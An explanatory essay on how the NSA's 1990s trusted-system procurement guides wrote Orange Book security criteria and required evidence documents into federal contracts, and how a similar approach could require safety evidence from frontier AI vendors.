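# How US government purchasing could require safety evidence from frontier AI vendors

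## What were the trusted-system procurement guides, and why apply them to AI?

The trusted-system procurement guides were manuals for US federal officials buying secure computers. The National Computer Security Center, a branch of the National Security Agency (NSA), wrote them in the early 1990s and planned four volumes. The first, *A Guide to the Procurement of Trusted Systems*, came out in December 1992. A trusted system was a computer system whose protection mechanisms had been checked against published security criteria. The Center wanted officials to write those criteria into their purchasing documents, so that vendors had to show their systems were secure both before and after winning a contract. Federal agencies now buy AI models whose safety they cannot check for themselves, and the guides give a worked example of how such a buyer can use a contract to get evidence.

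### Computers that buyers could not judge

In the 1960s, defense agencies ran classified jobs in batches on machines in locked vaults. Time-sharing let many people use one machine at once, which made the vault much less useful. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, most of whose flights were unclassified and a few secret. By 1970 the command wanted to let people without security clearances use a mainframe that held classified data. A Defense Science Board task force under Willis Ware had just reported that existing technology could not make such a machine safe.

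For most of the 1970s the Air Force and the Advanced Research Projects Agency paid contractors to build secure operating systems. Late in the decade Steve Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, pushed the department to publish criteria instead and have commercial vendors build products to meet them. Lipner says it is unclear where the idea came from. *New vistas on info-system security* describes the bargain that followed in late 1980. Industry would spend its own money on secure operating systems, the government would test them at no charge, and products that passed could be sold to government agencies without further qualification. In January 1981 the Defense Department set up a Computer Security Center at the NSA to do the testing. It later became the National Computer Security Center.

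Buyers needed somebody to evaluate computer systems for them. *Computers at Risk* (1991), a report by a National Research Council committee of specialists, gives the example of two painted picnic tables that look the same, one made of pressure-treated lumber and the other of untreated lumber. A careful shopper might find out which is which, but the committee thought computer technology was too complex for users in general to judge systems this way.

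Many agencies made little effort to require security in the systems they bought. *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of the same National Academies study, describes 30 federal requests for proposals from 1989 that the committee collected. Five had no security requirements, thirteen required access controls and six required auditing, though the committee acknowledged that the sample was small. The committee also described a database system that Sybase had designed to meet one of the government's security classes. The Air Force adopted it for the software that the Military Airlift Command used to track its flights. Because the Center had not yet finished its criteria for databases, the committee expected the Air Force to run the product for a full year with only the vendor's word on its security before there was any official finding.

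### The Orange Book and its classes

The Center published the criteria, called the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC), in 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) reissued them as a military standard. The department said they were meant to give users a yardstick, guide manufacturers on what to build, and provide a basis for security requirements in acquisition specifications. The procurement guides grew out of this last purpose.

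People called the document the Orange Book, after its cover. Companion volumes in other colours made up the Rainbow Series. The National Institute of Standards and Technology keeps a partial list of them for historical purposes, the DoD Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985). The list includes a Green Book on passwords, a Tan Book on audit and a Purple Book on formal verification. The institute withdrew the series on 1 January 2000 and marks it as outdated.

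The TCSEC sorted systems into four divisions, from D (minimal protection) up to A (verified protection), and into seven classes within them: D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. Each class took in the requirements of the one below. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Rainbow Books* preserves the full text, in which three of the classes come to this:

- **C2**, controlled access protection: every user logs in individually, the system keeps an audit trail of what each one does, and access rights can include or exclude a single person.
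- **B2**, structured protection: the system enforces secrecy labels on all users and data, and the developer supplies a formal model of the security policy, controls every change to the protected code and searches for covert channels, meaning paths by which a program can leak information around the access rules.
- **A1**, verified design: the system does what a B3 system does, and the developer uses formal, mathematical methods to show that the design obeys the security policy.

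The Center did not expect vendors to start with the highest classes. According to Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before its release, the Center added the C classes because most commercial products at the time had no label-based controls. He also says its staff called B1 "training wheels" for the classes above it.

The criteria came from the defense world and focused narrowly on preventing the disclosure of secrets. The National Research Council's appendix *The Orange Book* (1991) criticized them for giving too little attention to whether data stayed correct, covering little about networks, and offering vendors no reward for security beyond what a class strictly required.

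### Features and assurance

The TCSEC is based on a distinction between features, which are the protections themselves (a login, an access rule, an audit log), and assurance, which is the grounds for believing that the protections work. A1 and B3 systems have the same features, and a vendor moves from B3 to A1 by adding evidence that they work. Users can compare the features because they use them every day, but they may never see the evidence.

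Assurance also depends partly on what evidence the evaluator has. The National Research Council committee imagined two identical products, one built by cleared staff in a guarded building with every step documented, and the other built by uncleared staff in an ordinary office with few records. The second would probably get a much lower rating, though it was not necessarily less secure. The committee thought this was unavoidable at the time. Interfaces were too complex to test exhaustively, and nobody could yet mathematically verify a whole system from policy down to hardware, so evaluators relied on indirect evidence such as documentation and development practice.

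The Orange Book rated features and assurance on a single scale, so a vendor that wanted to combine simple C2 features with A1-grade proof would have found no class for the result. West German officials later drafted criteria that rated the two separately. The committee acknowledged that a single scale gave evaluators practice on similar products, concentrated demand on a few targets, and spared buyers from choosing combinations they did not understand. But it also gave sophisticated vendors no reason to build anything the scale did not describe.

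### The Evaluated Products List

A vendor that wanted a rating asked the Center for an evaluation. After both sides signed non-disclosure agreements, the vendor handed over complete design documents and source code, gave the evaluators a working system, and made staff available to answer detailed questions. For a C rating, a team of at least two people spent one to three months rerunning the developer's own tests and devising at least five new attacks. An A rating required at least three people, twenty-five attacks and three months, according to the TCSEC text in the Federation of American Scientists collection. The team told the vendor about flaws as it found them, so the vendor could fix them before the evaluation ended. The Center published a report with the rating but kept its vulnerability analysis inside the government on a need-to-know basis.

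The product and its rating then went onto the Evaluated Products List, which the NSA printed in a catalogue for buyers. With the list, officials who could not read source code themselves could rely on people who had read it.

The Center acknowledged that a listing had limits. Evaluators assessed a product apart from any particular use, so a rating was not permission to run it with real secrets. The listed version was sometimes older than the vendor's latest release. In October 1990 only twenty systems held a rating, thirteen of them at C2.

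The list was short, which caused a legal problem. The National Computer Security Center (1993) explained that if fewer than five listed products met an agency's needs, the agency could not require a listed product, because that would discriminate against other bidders. The agency also could not ask for "a B2 system", because only the Center could give a product that label, so the request amounted to requiring a listed product. Officials had to write out each requirement behind the label instead, and the practical reason for the guides was that most officials did not know how to do this.

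### How a federal purchase runs

The Center wrote the guides for the person who writes down what the agency wants, whom it called the procurement initiator. This person might be a program manager, user or security manager, and might work alone or in an office of several hundred people.

Buying a trusted system started with choosing which class to require, and the National Computer Security Center gave the Defense Department's method for calculating it. Officials rated the most sensitive data on the system from zero to seven, rated the least-cleared user on the same scale, and subtracted the second number from the first. A difference of one called for B1, two for B2, three for B3 and four for A1. At zero the minimum was C2, or no class at all if every user also had a need to know everything on the machine. For five and above, the table listed no class and noted that the need was beyond current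 computer technology. An agency that wanted to put its most sensitive data on a machine open to uncleared users could therefore learn, before spending anything, that it should not expect to find a suitable product.

The next step was the solicitation, usually a request for proposals (RFP). A standard RFP had thirteen lettered sections. Section C contained the specification and the statement of work (the tasks the contractor must perform), section L the instructions to bidders, and section M the factors the government would use to choose among them. Companies submitted proposals, and while government teams scored these, the contracting officer or a delegate handled contact with the bidders. Only the contracting officer can commit the government to a contract, but contracting officers seldom knew much about computer security, so the procurement initiator had to get the security language right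 beforehand.

At award, the solicitation became the contract, except for sections L and M. An agency could still ask for something it had left out, but the contractor could then fairly ask for more money. Contractors delivered manuals, test reports and design descriptions as well as machines.

Accepting a trusted system required two further judgments. First, technical staff certified the system by checking it, as installed, against its security requirements. Then an accrediting official, whom the Defense Department called the Designated Approving Authority, decided whether it could run with real data in its real setting. The official could approve the system outright, approve it for a limited period, or restrict it to certain conditions, such as use only in a crisis, and took responsibility for the remaining risk. A vendor's rating informed this decision but did not replace it.

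### The four volumes

The Center divided the work among four guides:

- **Volume 1** (December 1992), an introduction to computer security for people who buy and to buying for people who know security.
- **Volume 2** (June 1993), the TCSEC requirements rewritten as language for solicitations.
- **Volume 3** (February 1994), the National Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Contract Data Requirements List and Data Item Description Tutorial*, on the documents a contractor must deliver and what each must contain.
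- **Volume 4**, on how to evaluate a bidder's proposal, which the Center announced for 1993.

All four volumes were to deal with the simplest case, a single self-contained system, ideally one from the Evaluated Products List. The Defense Department had not settled its policy for systems made of several parts with different ratings. In July 1994 the National Computer Security Center published a trial revision of the second volume, *A Guide to Procurement of Single and Connected Systems*, that tried to cover these systems.

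### The same problem with a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An agency that buys access to one can watch it draft a memo or repair a program, much as a buyer in 1990 could watch a login screen work. But the agency cannot tell from this whether a persistent user could talk the model into helping with a weapon, or whether the model will keep following its instructions when it runs unmonitored for hours inside the agency's own network. The developer is better placed to find out, and the agency will see the developer's test results only if the developer chooses to publish them or a contract requires it to share them. The guides are relevant to AI because they show how an agency could make a purchase depend on evidence that only the vendor could produce. It is uncertain how much of the method would work for AI, since a developer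 may not know the answers itself and may change the model after the sale.

Safety evidence for a frontier model means test results, analyses and records that bear on whether the model will cause serious harm or act outside its operator's intentions. The Orange Book's term for this is assurance. If a model has a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, the filter itself is a feature, and the safety evidence is a record of how outside testers spent a month trying to get past it and how often they succeeded. Other examples are a log of incidents among existing customers and an analysis of what changed between the version the developer tested and the version it is selling. A vendor's unsupported claim that its model is safe does not count, and neither does a high score on a coding test, unless the test bears on some harm. Unfavourable results do count. If testers got past the filter in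 an afternoon, an agency would want to read their report before signing a contract.

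## How did the guides turn security criteria into contract requirements?

The second volume of the series, dated 30 June 1993, is mostly a model solicitation. Howard L. Johnson of Information Intelligence Sciences, a contractor, wrote it for the National Computer Security Center. An official who had already chosen a class could go through it topic by topic and copy the wording for that class, printed in bold, into a request for proposals. Under each topic, Johnson added background reading and some "procurement considerations", warnings about problems that had arisen in earlier purchases or probably would in later ones. The reading did not normally bind bidders, and the warnings did so only if the official turned them into requirements.

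### Where security went in a solicitation

A federal solicitation had thirteen fixed sections, so Johnson had to work out which should contain security text. A dash in the table means he supplied none for that section.

| Section | Contents | Security text |
|---|---|---|
| A | Solicitation and contract form | – |
| B | Supplies or services, with prices | – |
| C | Description, specifications, statement of work | What the system must do, and what work the contractor must carry out to show that it does it |
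| D | Packaging and marking | – |
| E | Inspection and acceptance | – |
| F | Deliveries and performance | The list of security documents due, and how much time security checks may take |
| G | Contract administration data | – |
| H | Special contract requirements | Often relevant (data rights, site access, maintenance), but Johnson left the wording to the agency |
| I | Contract clauses | – |
| J | List of attachments | Document list, glossary, acronyms, references |
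| K | Bidders' representations and certifications | – |
| L | Instructions to bidders | What a proposal must explain, such as the test plan and who is responsible for security |
| M | Evaluation factors for award | Left to the fourth volume |

Most of the security text went into section C, which Johnson split into specifications, covering twenty topics, and a statement of work, covering ten. He also had officials attach the Orange Book's glossary word for word and treat it as part of the specification, so a bidder could not later argue that "user" or "object" meant something else in the contract.

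### Why the Orange Book could not go in whole

The Department of Defense had named purchasing as one of the uses of the Orange Book, but attaching the chapter on the chosen class to a solicitation was not enough. Each chapter mixes statements about what the system does with work the developer must do and documents the developer must produce. A solicitation lists these separately because the agency tests the system, supervises the work and receives the documents.

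Covert channels (hidden leaks), which come up in several places at class B2, are a good example. The paragraph on audit requires the system to be able to record events that somebody could use to exploit a channel. A paragraph on assurance requires the developer to search thoroughly for channels and measure or estimate how fast each one can leak. The paragraph on design documentation requires the developer to write up the results. Johnson put the recording of events into the specification for audit and the search into the statement of work. For the results, he added a Covert Channel Analysis Report to the list of documents due.

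For seventeen of the twenty specification topics, the National Computer Security Center gave officials little more than a list of Orange Book paragraph numbers, one for each class, and told them to repeat the paragraph verbatim. Johnson wrote new text for the other three. His text on covert channels went further than the Orange Book, which he acknowledged required only analysis. It called for vendors to eliminate, where possible, any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds, or else make its use auditable. He advised officials to agree with the bidder on what the stronger wording meant before awarding the contract.

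Johnson's list of paragraph numbers contains some mistakes. Mandatory access control is the rule that a person without the right clearance cannot read a labelled file, whatever the file's owner wants. It is the main thing that B1 adds to C2, and the Orange Book sets it out in paragraph 3.1.1.4. Johnson's list gives the paragraphs to copy for B2, B3 and A1 but leaves out B1, so an official who followed the guide mechanically for a B1 system would have omitted its most important protection. For C2, he sends the official to two paragraphs that do not exist, 2.2.1.3.2.2 and 2.2.3.1.4.

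### Following the audit requirement into a contract

To require an audit trail, an official buying a C2 system would turn to topic C.2.14 of the model solicitation, which refers to paragraph 2.2.2.2 of the Orange Book. That paragraph requires the system to keep a log, protect it from tampering and limit who can read it. The system must be able to record logins, file openings, program starts, deletions, and operators' and administrators' actions. Each entry gives the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. A login entry also shows where the request came from, and a file entry shows the file's name. The administrator must be able to audit any individual user.

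For a B2 system the same topic points to paragraph 3.2.2.2, which contains all of this and four additions:

- An entry about a file also gives the file's security level.
- The administrator can select what to audit by security level as well as by user.
- The system can log anybody who overrides the secrecy markings on printed output.
- The system can log the events that somebody could use to exploit a known covert channel.

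The official copied the whole Orange Book paragraph, but it left several things for the agency to decide and led to text in several parts of the contract. The guide advised that administrators should be able to adjust the amount of logging, but not below a minimum set by the accrediting official, and that the system should stop them from switching it off or altering the log. Because logging slows a machine down, Johnson suggested text for section F in which bidders stated how long their system took to write and retrieve an entry. In section L, bidders described how the system would create and protect the log. The statement of work required the contractor to write a manual for administrators that explained the format of the entries and how to examine them.

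Some protections hardly changed between classes. Discretionary access control, which lets users decide who else may open their files, has the same wording at C2, B1 and B2. An agency that paid for B2 got the same rule with better evidence that the system enforced it. Testers at C2 looked for obvious ways around the protections, while at B2 a team that understood the system in detail analysed its design documents, source code and object code. The developer then had to correct every flaw the team found. Johnson put this testing in the statement of work because the contractor had to supply or support the labour.

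Wording copied from the criteria into a contract could still be ambiguous. B2 required the system to be "relatively resistant to penetration", one of several phrases that Johnson said the two sides could read differently. He told officials to explain what they would accept, and recommended agreeing before award on who would carry out the penetration analysis and what would happen with its results. The National Computer Security Center had warned in the first volume that specifying security was "extremely difficult". If the text turned out to be inadequate after award, the agency would have to renegotiate with the contractor it had already chosen.

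### What a solicitation could not ask for

Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 and related rules, a losing bidder could protest a purchase that restricted competition unfairly, and the agency might have to give up its selection. This is the reason for the five-product rule on the Evaluated Products List. The National Computer Security Center explained that the five products had to meet all of an agency's stated requirements, not only those on security, so a product with the right rating but too little storage did not count. In October 1990 only seven products held a rating other than C2, so an agency that needed B2 would probably have had trouble finding five even before adding its other requirements. Johnson also pointed out that the government controlled who got onto the list, so a company without a rating could not get one on its own.

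By the same reasoning, agencies could not write "a B2 system is required", since only evaluated products could carry the B2 label. This convention had developed to stop vendors from misrepresenting their products. If an agency had a system built to every B2 requirement and checked it thoroughly, it could still say only that the system had been certified against those requirements. The guide treats this as a weaker claim for two reasons. Building a system to order can introduce new requirements that conflict with the Orange Book or change its intended meaning. Also, the people who certify a single installation generally have less experience than the NSA's evaluators, and their findings do not carry over to the next installation.

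To spell out the B2 requirements instead, an agency had to put seventeen paragraphs from the Orange Book and Johnson's text on covert channels in the specifications, and eight groups of tasks in the statement of work. For a C2 system, it needed six paragraphs and five groups of tasks. Listed products still had an advantage, because an agency could give credit for their lower cost and risk when it compared bids.

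The Center also treated the features and assurances of a class as inseparable. A system counted as secure in the Orange Book's sense only if it met every requirement of some class. If an agency dropped the covert channel analysis from a B2 purchase to save money, nobody could certify the result at B2. Adding a requirement could exclude all the listed products, which the NSA had already examined, because vendors had built them to the class as published. Johnson's own limit on covert channels might have excluded a listed B2 product with a fast channel that it could not log.

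He allowed changes but advised officials to have the NSA or a similar organization review each one, and to write access control requirements that at least some existing commercial products could meet. The finished text had to allow listed products without excluding others, and it had to satisfy the official who would later approve the system for use. The easiest way to do all this was to copy a class unchanged. That saved effort for agencies with ordinary needs, but agencies with unusual needs had to choose between the requirements they wanted and the products on sale.

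### Systems made of many parts

The published guides covered only single systems because the Defense Department had not settled its policy on combined ones. A program manager whose system combined several computers, some of them never evaluated, had to extrapolate from the guides' principles and from the Center's companion books on networks, databases and add-on security products.

Johnson had already drafted an answer in a revision of the second volume, delivered in March 1993, that dealt with "complex, evolving, multipolicy systems". He died that May, before either version came out. The National Computer Security Center published the revision in July 1994 as Technical Report 004 and called it a strawman, meaning a draft offered for criticism.

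The draft divides a system into "domains of constant policy", parts that each have a clear boundary, one security policy and one set of protection mechanisms. For each domain, the agency records seven facts: the lowest and highest classification of its data, the lowest and highest clearance of its users, any special categories, whether it already exists or must still be bought or built, and what evaluation it has had. The agency uses these facts to work out a class for each domain, but assigns none to the system as a whole.

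Connecting two domains can make both riskier. Suppose a domain's most sensitive data and its least-cleared user both rate three on the scale described earlier. The difference is zero, so C2 is enough. If the agency connects this domain to another with a user who rates one, data may reach that user, and Johnson would recalculate the first domain's risk with the lower clearance. The difference is now two, which requires B2. Johnson had agencies check every pair of domains that might communicate. The agencies also calculated how much risk each domain added to the others, to see where a policy change or an added guard would help most. They repeated the assessment once they had a design, and the accrediting official then decided whether to accept the remaining risk.

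Johnson also asked for two kinds of policy that the Orange Book did not contain. An interface policy governs what may pass between each pair of communicating domains. It can be stricter than their classes suggest if the people responsible for one domain distrust the other. A global policy covers matters that every domain has to handle consistently, such as audit. Officials would still copy the audit paragraph for each domain, but two domains with good logs might give the same person different user names, so nobody could trace that person's actions across the system. The draft therefore required the domains together to satisfy the strictest audit requirement that applied to any of them.

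The draft was unfinished in some respects. Johnson allowed domains to overlap only where they shared a mechanism such as a log, and he acknowledged that this might be too restrictive. He also put the interface and global policies under "interpretation", a heading he said bidders should not treat as a requirement, although much of the text under it uses "shall". An official who wanted to enforce these policies would have had to move them. The draft was stricter than the published volume on the Evaluated Products List. It dropped the threshold of five and said that a solicitation could not require a listed product at all, because the list was too short.

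### A document to copy from

Johnson could work this way because the Orange Book was already public, the Defense Department had adopted it as a standard, and its sentences were definite enough to go into a contract. He could leave others to argue about what counted as secure and concentrate on putting their words in the right sections.

AI safety has no agreed document of this kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes the nearest equivalent to the Orange Book's classes, a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, outside auditors typically spend a few weeks testing one system through its programming interface and accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At the second, they spend months, interview staff, repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. The upper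 two levels involve years of access or continuous monitoring, and the paper describes them as not yet feasible. It recommends that governments write audit requirements into procurement, with stronger requirements for uses such as health and defense.

These levels grade the audit, not the product. A high-level audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. If a contract called for a second-level audit, the agency would therefore know how closely the auditor had looked, but the model would not have to pass anything. The agency would still need separate contract terms specifying which findings were acceptable. Brundage and colleagues also face a version of Johnson's problem with connected systems. They warn against judging a company's risks from tests of one model, since harm can also come from the surrounding software, the hardware and how the company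 makes decisions.

The federal government has written its own testing framework, but officials cannot copy it. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalized a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the country should not accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on faith in institutions, without verifiable evidence.

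Other bodies have published work on how to test models. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology introduced a platform that grades models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A performance grade could support a requirement, but someone would first have to decide what grade is safe enough for each use. In the same month, an international network of government AI institutes completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that members still had open questions about how to evaluate AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. California has had a frontier AI law since 2025, but *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats important choices about how to implement it as still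 open.

Congress has come closest to repeating the way the Orange Book's criteria got into contracts. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. It requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the department must then write the framework into its acquisition rules and its certification program for contractors. Officials would then have common text to use in contracts. But the framework covers cybersecurity and physical security, such as protecting a model from theft or tampering, and a model protected in these ways can still help a user build a weapon.

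Section 1533 of the same act sets up a team to write a standard way of assessing the models that the department uses. ARI, an advocacy group, counts this among the act's successes in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. The standard could come closer to covering safety, depending on what the team decides to assess. Until there is an agreed text, an official who wants to limit how often testers may get past a model's safeguards has to write that requirement from scratch and be ready to defend it if a losing bidder protests.

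## How did the guides oblige a vendor to hand over evidence?

To obtain evidence from a vendor, the contract had to list a report, give its due date and specify its contents. A task in the statement of work, such as the search for covert channels at B2, did not by itself oblige the contractor to share its findings. *A Guide to Procurement of Trusted Systems* (Fowler, 1994) explains how to write these requirements in the third volume of the series. Joan Fowler worked for Grumman Data Systems, a contractor. Her volume covers only the documents that the Orange Book calls for, not the many others that a military software project had to produce.

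### From a task to a document

A paragraph in the statement of work set a task, such as the covert channel search, and cited a line on the contract data requirements list (CDRL), which officials filled in on DD Form 1423. That line gave the title, due dates and recipients of the document the vendor had to deliver. It also cited a data item description (DID), which specified the document's contents and layout. Each line cited one DID, but a single task could require several lines.

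All of this was part of the contract, so a vendor that delivered a late or incomplete report had failed to perform. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for the Acquisition and Management of Technical Data* (1993) told officials to apply contractual remedies early, where necessary, to correct defective data. "Data" here meant recorded information in any form, whether technical, financial or managerial.

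Officials seldom had to write a DID themselves. The department had about 2,000 approved ones and published an index of them twice a year, which had only recently come to cover everything the Orange Book required. Fowler printed fourteen DIDs for security documents, twelve specific to security and two general-purpose ones for test procedures and test reports. Benzel, Rothnie and Crocker (1993) report in *Integrated Trusted System Development Environment* that the Air Force had had draft security DIDs since 1988 and was using them on some purchases.

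A bidder used the DID to estimate what a document would cost, and the winning contractor used it as a guide to writing the document. Each DID also carries an official estimate of the paperwork burden, but the estimate is the same 110 hours for a user's guide as for a formal mathematical model, so it cannot have helped much with pricing.

When the document arrived, officials compared it with the DID, which Fowler calls a "ruler". They could check only completeness this way. For example, they could see whether a covert channel report contained the right types of information, but not whether the contractor had missed the worst channel. Someone with technical knowledge had to judge that, and the CDRL had a space for naming the office responsible.

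### One line on the data list

The form had 26 numbered blocks, and the first sixteen contained contractual information. For a covert channel report, an official would have filled in the main ones roughly as follows:

| Block | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sequence number | A001, A002 and so on |
| 2 | Title | Covert Channel Analysis Report, exactly as on the DID |
| 4 | Authority | DI-MISC-81345, the number of the DID |
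| 5 | Contract reference | The paragraph in the statement of work that sets the task |
| 6 | Technical office | The office that judges whether the report is technically adequate |
| 8 | Approval | "A" if the contractor needs the government's written approval |
| 10 | Frequency | "OTIME", meaning one time |
| 12, 13 | First and later submissions | "See Block 16", because the dates depend on a project review |
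| 14 | Distribution | Each recipient and number of copies; "20/0" means twenty ordinary copies and none on a reproducible medium |
| 16 | Remarks | The delivery schedule, and any parts of the DID that do not apply |

Fowler warned that officials often made the mistake of writing "as required" in the frequency block, perhaps thinking that this let the government ask for a document whenever it wanted one. But bidders could not price an unknown number of reports, so they had to read the entry as "not required" and leave the cost out. The agency could then have to pay extra for drafts and reviews. Fowler advised stating the exact number of drafts in the remarks.

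"One time" meant once for each version of the system. An agency that expected three releases needed three lines citing the same DID. This matters for products that change after the sale, as AI models do.

Fowler's sample forms tied delivery dates to formal reviews of the project. The contractor had to deliver a draft 30 days before a review, the government then had 45 days to comment, and the final version was due 60 days after the comments. If both sides used all their time, the final version would arrive 75 days after the review. Fowler acknowledged that she had chosen the numbers arbitrarily and told officials to substitute their own.

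She argued more firmly for staggering the deliveries, since some documents build on others. An agency that requested everything at one milestone gave the contractor no time to work in the right order. If the agency first saw the documents when accreditation began, it also lost the chance to correct the work while it was under way.

Approving a document was separate from accepting it. Acceptance meant that the government took the document as performance of part of the contract. If the official also put an "A" in block 8, the contractor needed written approval at a stage specified in the remarks, for example before final acceptance. The sample forms left this block empty, so officials had to decide how much control they wanted.

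### What a buyer received at C2, B2 and A1

An agency that ordered the full set received seven kinds of document for a C2 system, eleven for B2 and thirteen for A1:

| Document | C2 | B2 | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Features User's Guide | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted Facility Manual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Philosophy of Protection Report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design Specification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
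| Security Test Plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test Procedures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test Reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal Security Policy Model | – | Yes | Yes |
| Descriptive Top-Level Specification | – | Yes | Yes |
| Covert Channel Analysis Report | – | Yes | Yes |
| Configuration Management Plan | – | Yes | Yes |
| Formal Top-Level Specification | – | – | Yes |
| Verification Report | – | – | Yes |
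| **Total** | **7** | **11** | **13** |

Fowler's summary table also marks the formal top-level specification at B2, but this looks like a mistake, because her instructions and the DID require it only at A1. The totals understate the difference between classes, since many of the documents listed in all three columns had to contain more for the higher classes.

The Security Features User's Guide explained to ordinary users how to use the protections and what to expect when, for example, the system refused access to a file. The DID called for the guide to include the exact text of every response from a security mechanism, and recommended charts, figures and caricatures for readers without security training. The Trusted Facility Manual, for administrators and operators, covered the audit log, which privileges to control and, at B2, how to rebuild the protected software securely from source code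 after changing it.

**Design documents.** The Philosophy of Protection Report gave an overview of the security policy and the mechanisms that enforced it. Fowler suggested asking for it with the proposal, so officials would have it while they compared bids. The Design Specification was more detailed. Engineers had to be able to work out from it how a change would affect the protections before anyone made the change.

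At B2 the contractor also wrote a descriptive top-level specification, an account in English of how the protected software behaves at its boundary with the rest of the system, including its error messages. At A1 it wrote a second version in mathematical notation and a verification report that matched this version to the source code. If any code matched nothing in the specification, the contractor had to justify it convincingly and show that it was not a Trojan horse (hidden hostile code).

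The **security policy model** was a document that stated the system's access rules mathematically. The contractor had to prove that the rules were consistent with the model's axioms and sufficient to enforce the policy. It also had to list every assumption and explain what would happen if one failed. For a B1 system, the agency could choose an informal model, supported by arguments rather than proofs.

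The test plan listed every test in order, with its purpose and the criteria for passing. The procedures described each step in enough detail for someone else to repeat the whole program, and the reports included all the recorded data. A buyer with all three could have rerun any test whose result it doubted. At B2, the plan also had to explain how the contractor would retest each flaw after fixing it and check that the fix had not introduced a new one.

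The **configuration management plan** covered changes to the system over its whole life. In it, the contractor described the tools it would use to compare each new version of the protected software with the previous one, to confirm that only approved changes had been made, and how it would keep a history of every change. At A1, the controls also covered hardware, firmware and the master copies the contractor used to produce the system. Most of the other documents described a particular version, so the buyer depended on this plan for assurance about later ones.

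### Cutting a description down

A single DID usually covered several classes, and officials deleted what they did not need by writing instructions in block 16. The department called this tailoring. The covert channel report is a good example. At every class from B2 up, it had to describe the protected software and the methods that the contractor had used to look for channels, such as measurements or engineering estimates. The DID then set out further requirements by class:

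- **B2 and above:** the storage channels that the contractor found, in which one program leaks information by changing something that another can observe, such as whether a file exists. The report gave the maximum leak rate of each, the trade-offs in restricting it, the events that an audit log could record to detect its use, and the leak rates of channels that the log could not detect.
- **B3 and above:** the same for timing channels, in which a program signals by varying how long an operation takes.
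- **A1:** formal methods in the analysis, and a justification for leaving any known channel in place.

A B2 buyer kept the first of these and deleted the other two. If the buyer forgot to delete them, bidders had to price an analysis of timing channels and a formal treatment that the agency didn't need.

Fowler's written instructions do not match the printed forms. For a B2 covert channel report, she tells the official to delete subsections 10.4 and 10.5. The form has no such subsections, so the instruction would have removed nothing. The requirements for B3 and A1 are in 10.3.2 and 10.3.3. The mistake is worse for the Security Features User's Guide at C2, where she tells the official to delete 10.3 and 10.4, which contain all the printed form's requirements on the guide's substance. The contractor would have been left with instructions about the cover sheet, the margins and the three-ring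 binder. A bidder would probably have asked what the agency meant, but officials still needed to read the form before copying the deletions.

Officials could delete requirements from a standard DID but could not add any. For a document that no standard DID covered, they needed a one-time DID, which applied to a single contract. Only authorized Defense Department offices could issue one. Fowler warned that one-time DIDs could make a document more expensive, especially if they were too specific. Asking for a new kind of evidence was therefore harder than asking for less than the Orange Book required.

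The department's general policy also favoured asking for less. Its procedures defined tailoring as obtaining only the "minimum essential" data and data rights. Fowler agreed that agencies should not pay for documents they would not use, but she gave examples of savings that could cost more later. Cutting the security analysis could lead to a system that lost or exposed data. An agency could also delete information that it would need for certification, accreditation or maintenance, and buying it afterwards might be prohibitively expensive. She recommended having security staff review the deletions and keeping a file of the reasons for them.

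Agencies could save money without giving up any content. Fowler advised them to accept the vendor's own format, including any format the vendor had agreed on with the NSA during an evaluation, because reformatting commercial documents was expensive. Agencies could also drop the exhaustive index that the DIDs called for. The contractor could put the security material for some design documents, and for the configuration management plan, into its ordinary project documents, as long as it marked that material.

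Benzel and colleagues at the company Trusted Information Systems took this last idea further. They went through the department's standard software documents line by line and added the Orange Book's requirements where they fitted. For example, the contents of the Trusted Facility Manual went into the ordinary operator's manual. They had also hoped to merge the formal policy model and the Philosophy of Protection Report into the early requirements documents, but found that the two processes involved different kinds of work at that stage. They wrote separate DIDs for those two items and for the covert channel report.

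### Paying for evidence that the NSA had already seen

A vendor whose product was on the Evaluated Products List had already produced the documents for the product's class and shown them to the NSA's evaluators. But the National Computer Security Center warned that only the user and administrator manuals normally came with the product. An agency had to order the rest specifically in every purchase. Because the documents could be highly proprietary, the vendor might charge more for the detailed ones than the agency could afford.

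The cost was likely to be even higher for a product that was not on the list, because the security documents probably did not exist. Somebody had to write them for that purchase, and might first need to buy a source code licence. The Center said that developing documents would always cost the government substantially more than buying existing ones. This gave vendors a reason to go through an evaluation, since they could then offer the documents more cheaply than competitors who had yet to write them. For a product still under evaluation, the documents available depended on how far the evaluation had progressed.

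The Center told officials to weigh the cost of detailed documents against their real need for them, particularly if the product was on the list. An agency could rely on the NSA's evaluation instead, but that covered the generic product. If an agency had the product modified, the standard documents would not describe the changes unless the vendor had made them and the agency bought the updated version. Maintenance staff also needed design documents to judge whether a later change would weaken security. Fowler gives no prices, so it is hard to tell how often cost was the obstacle.

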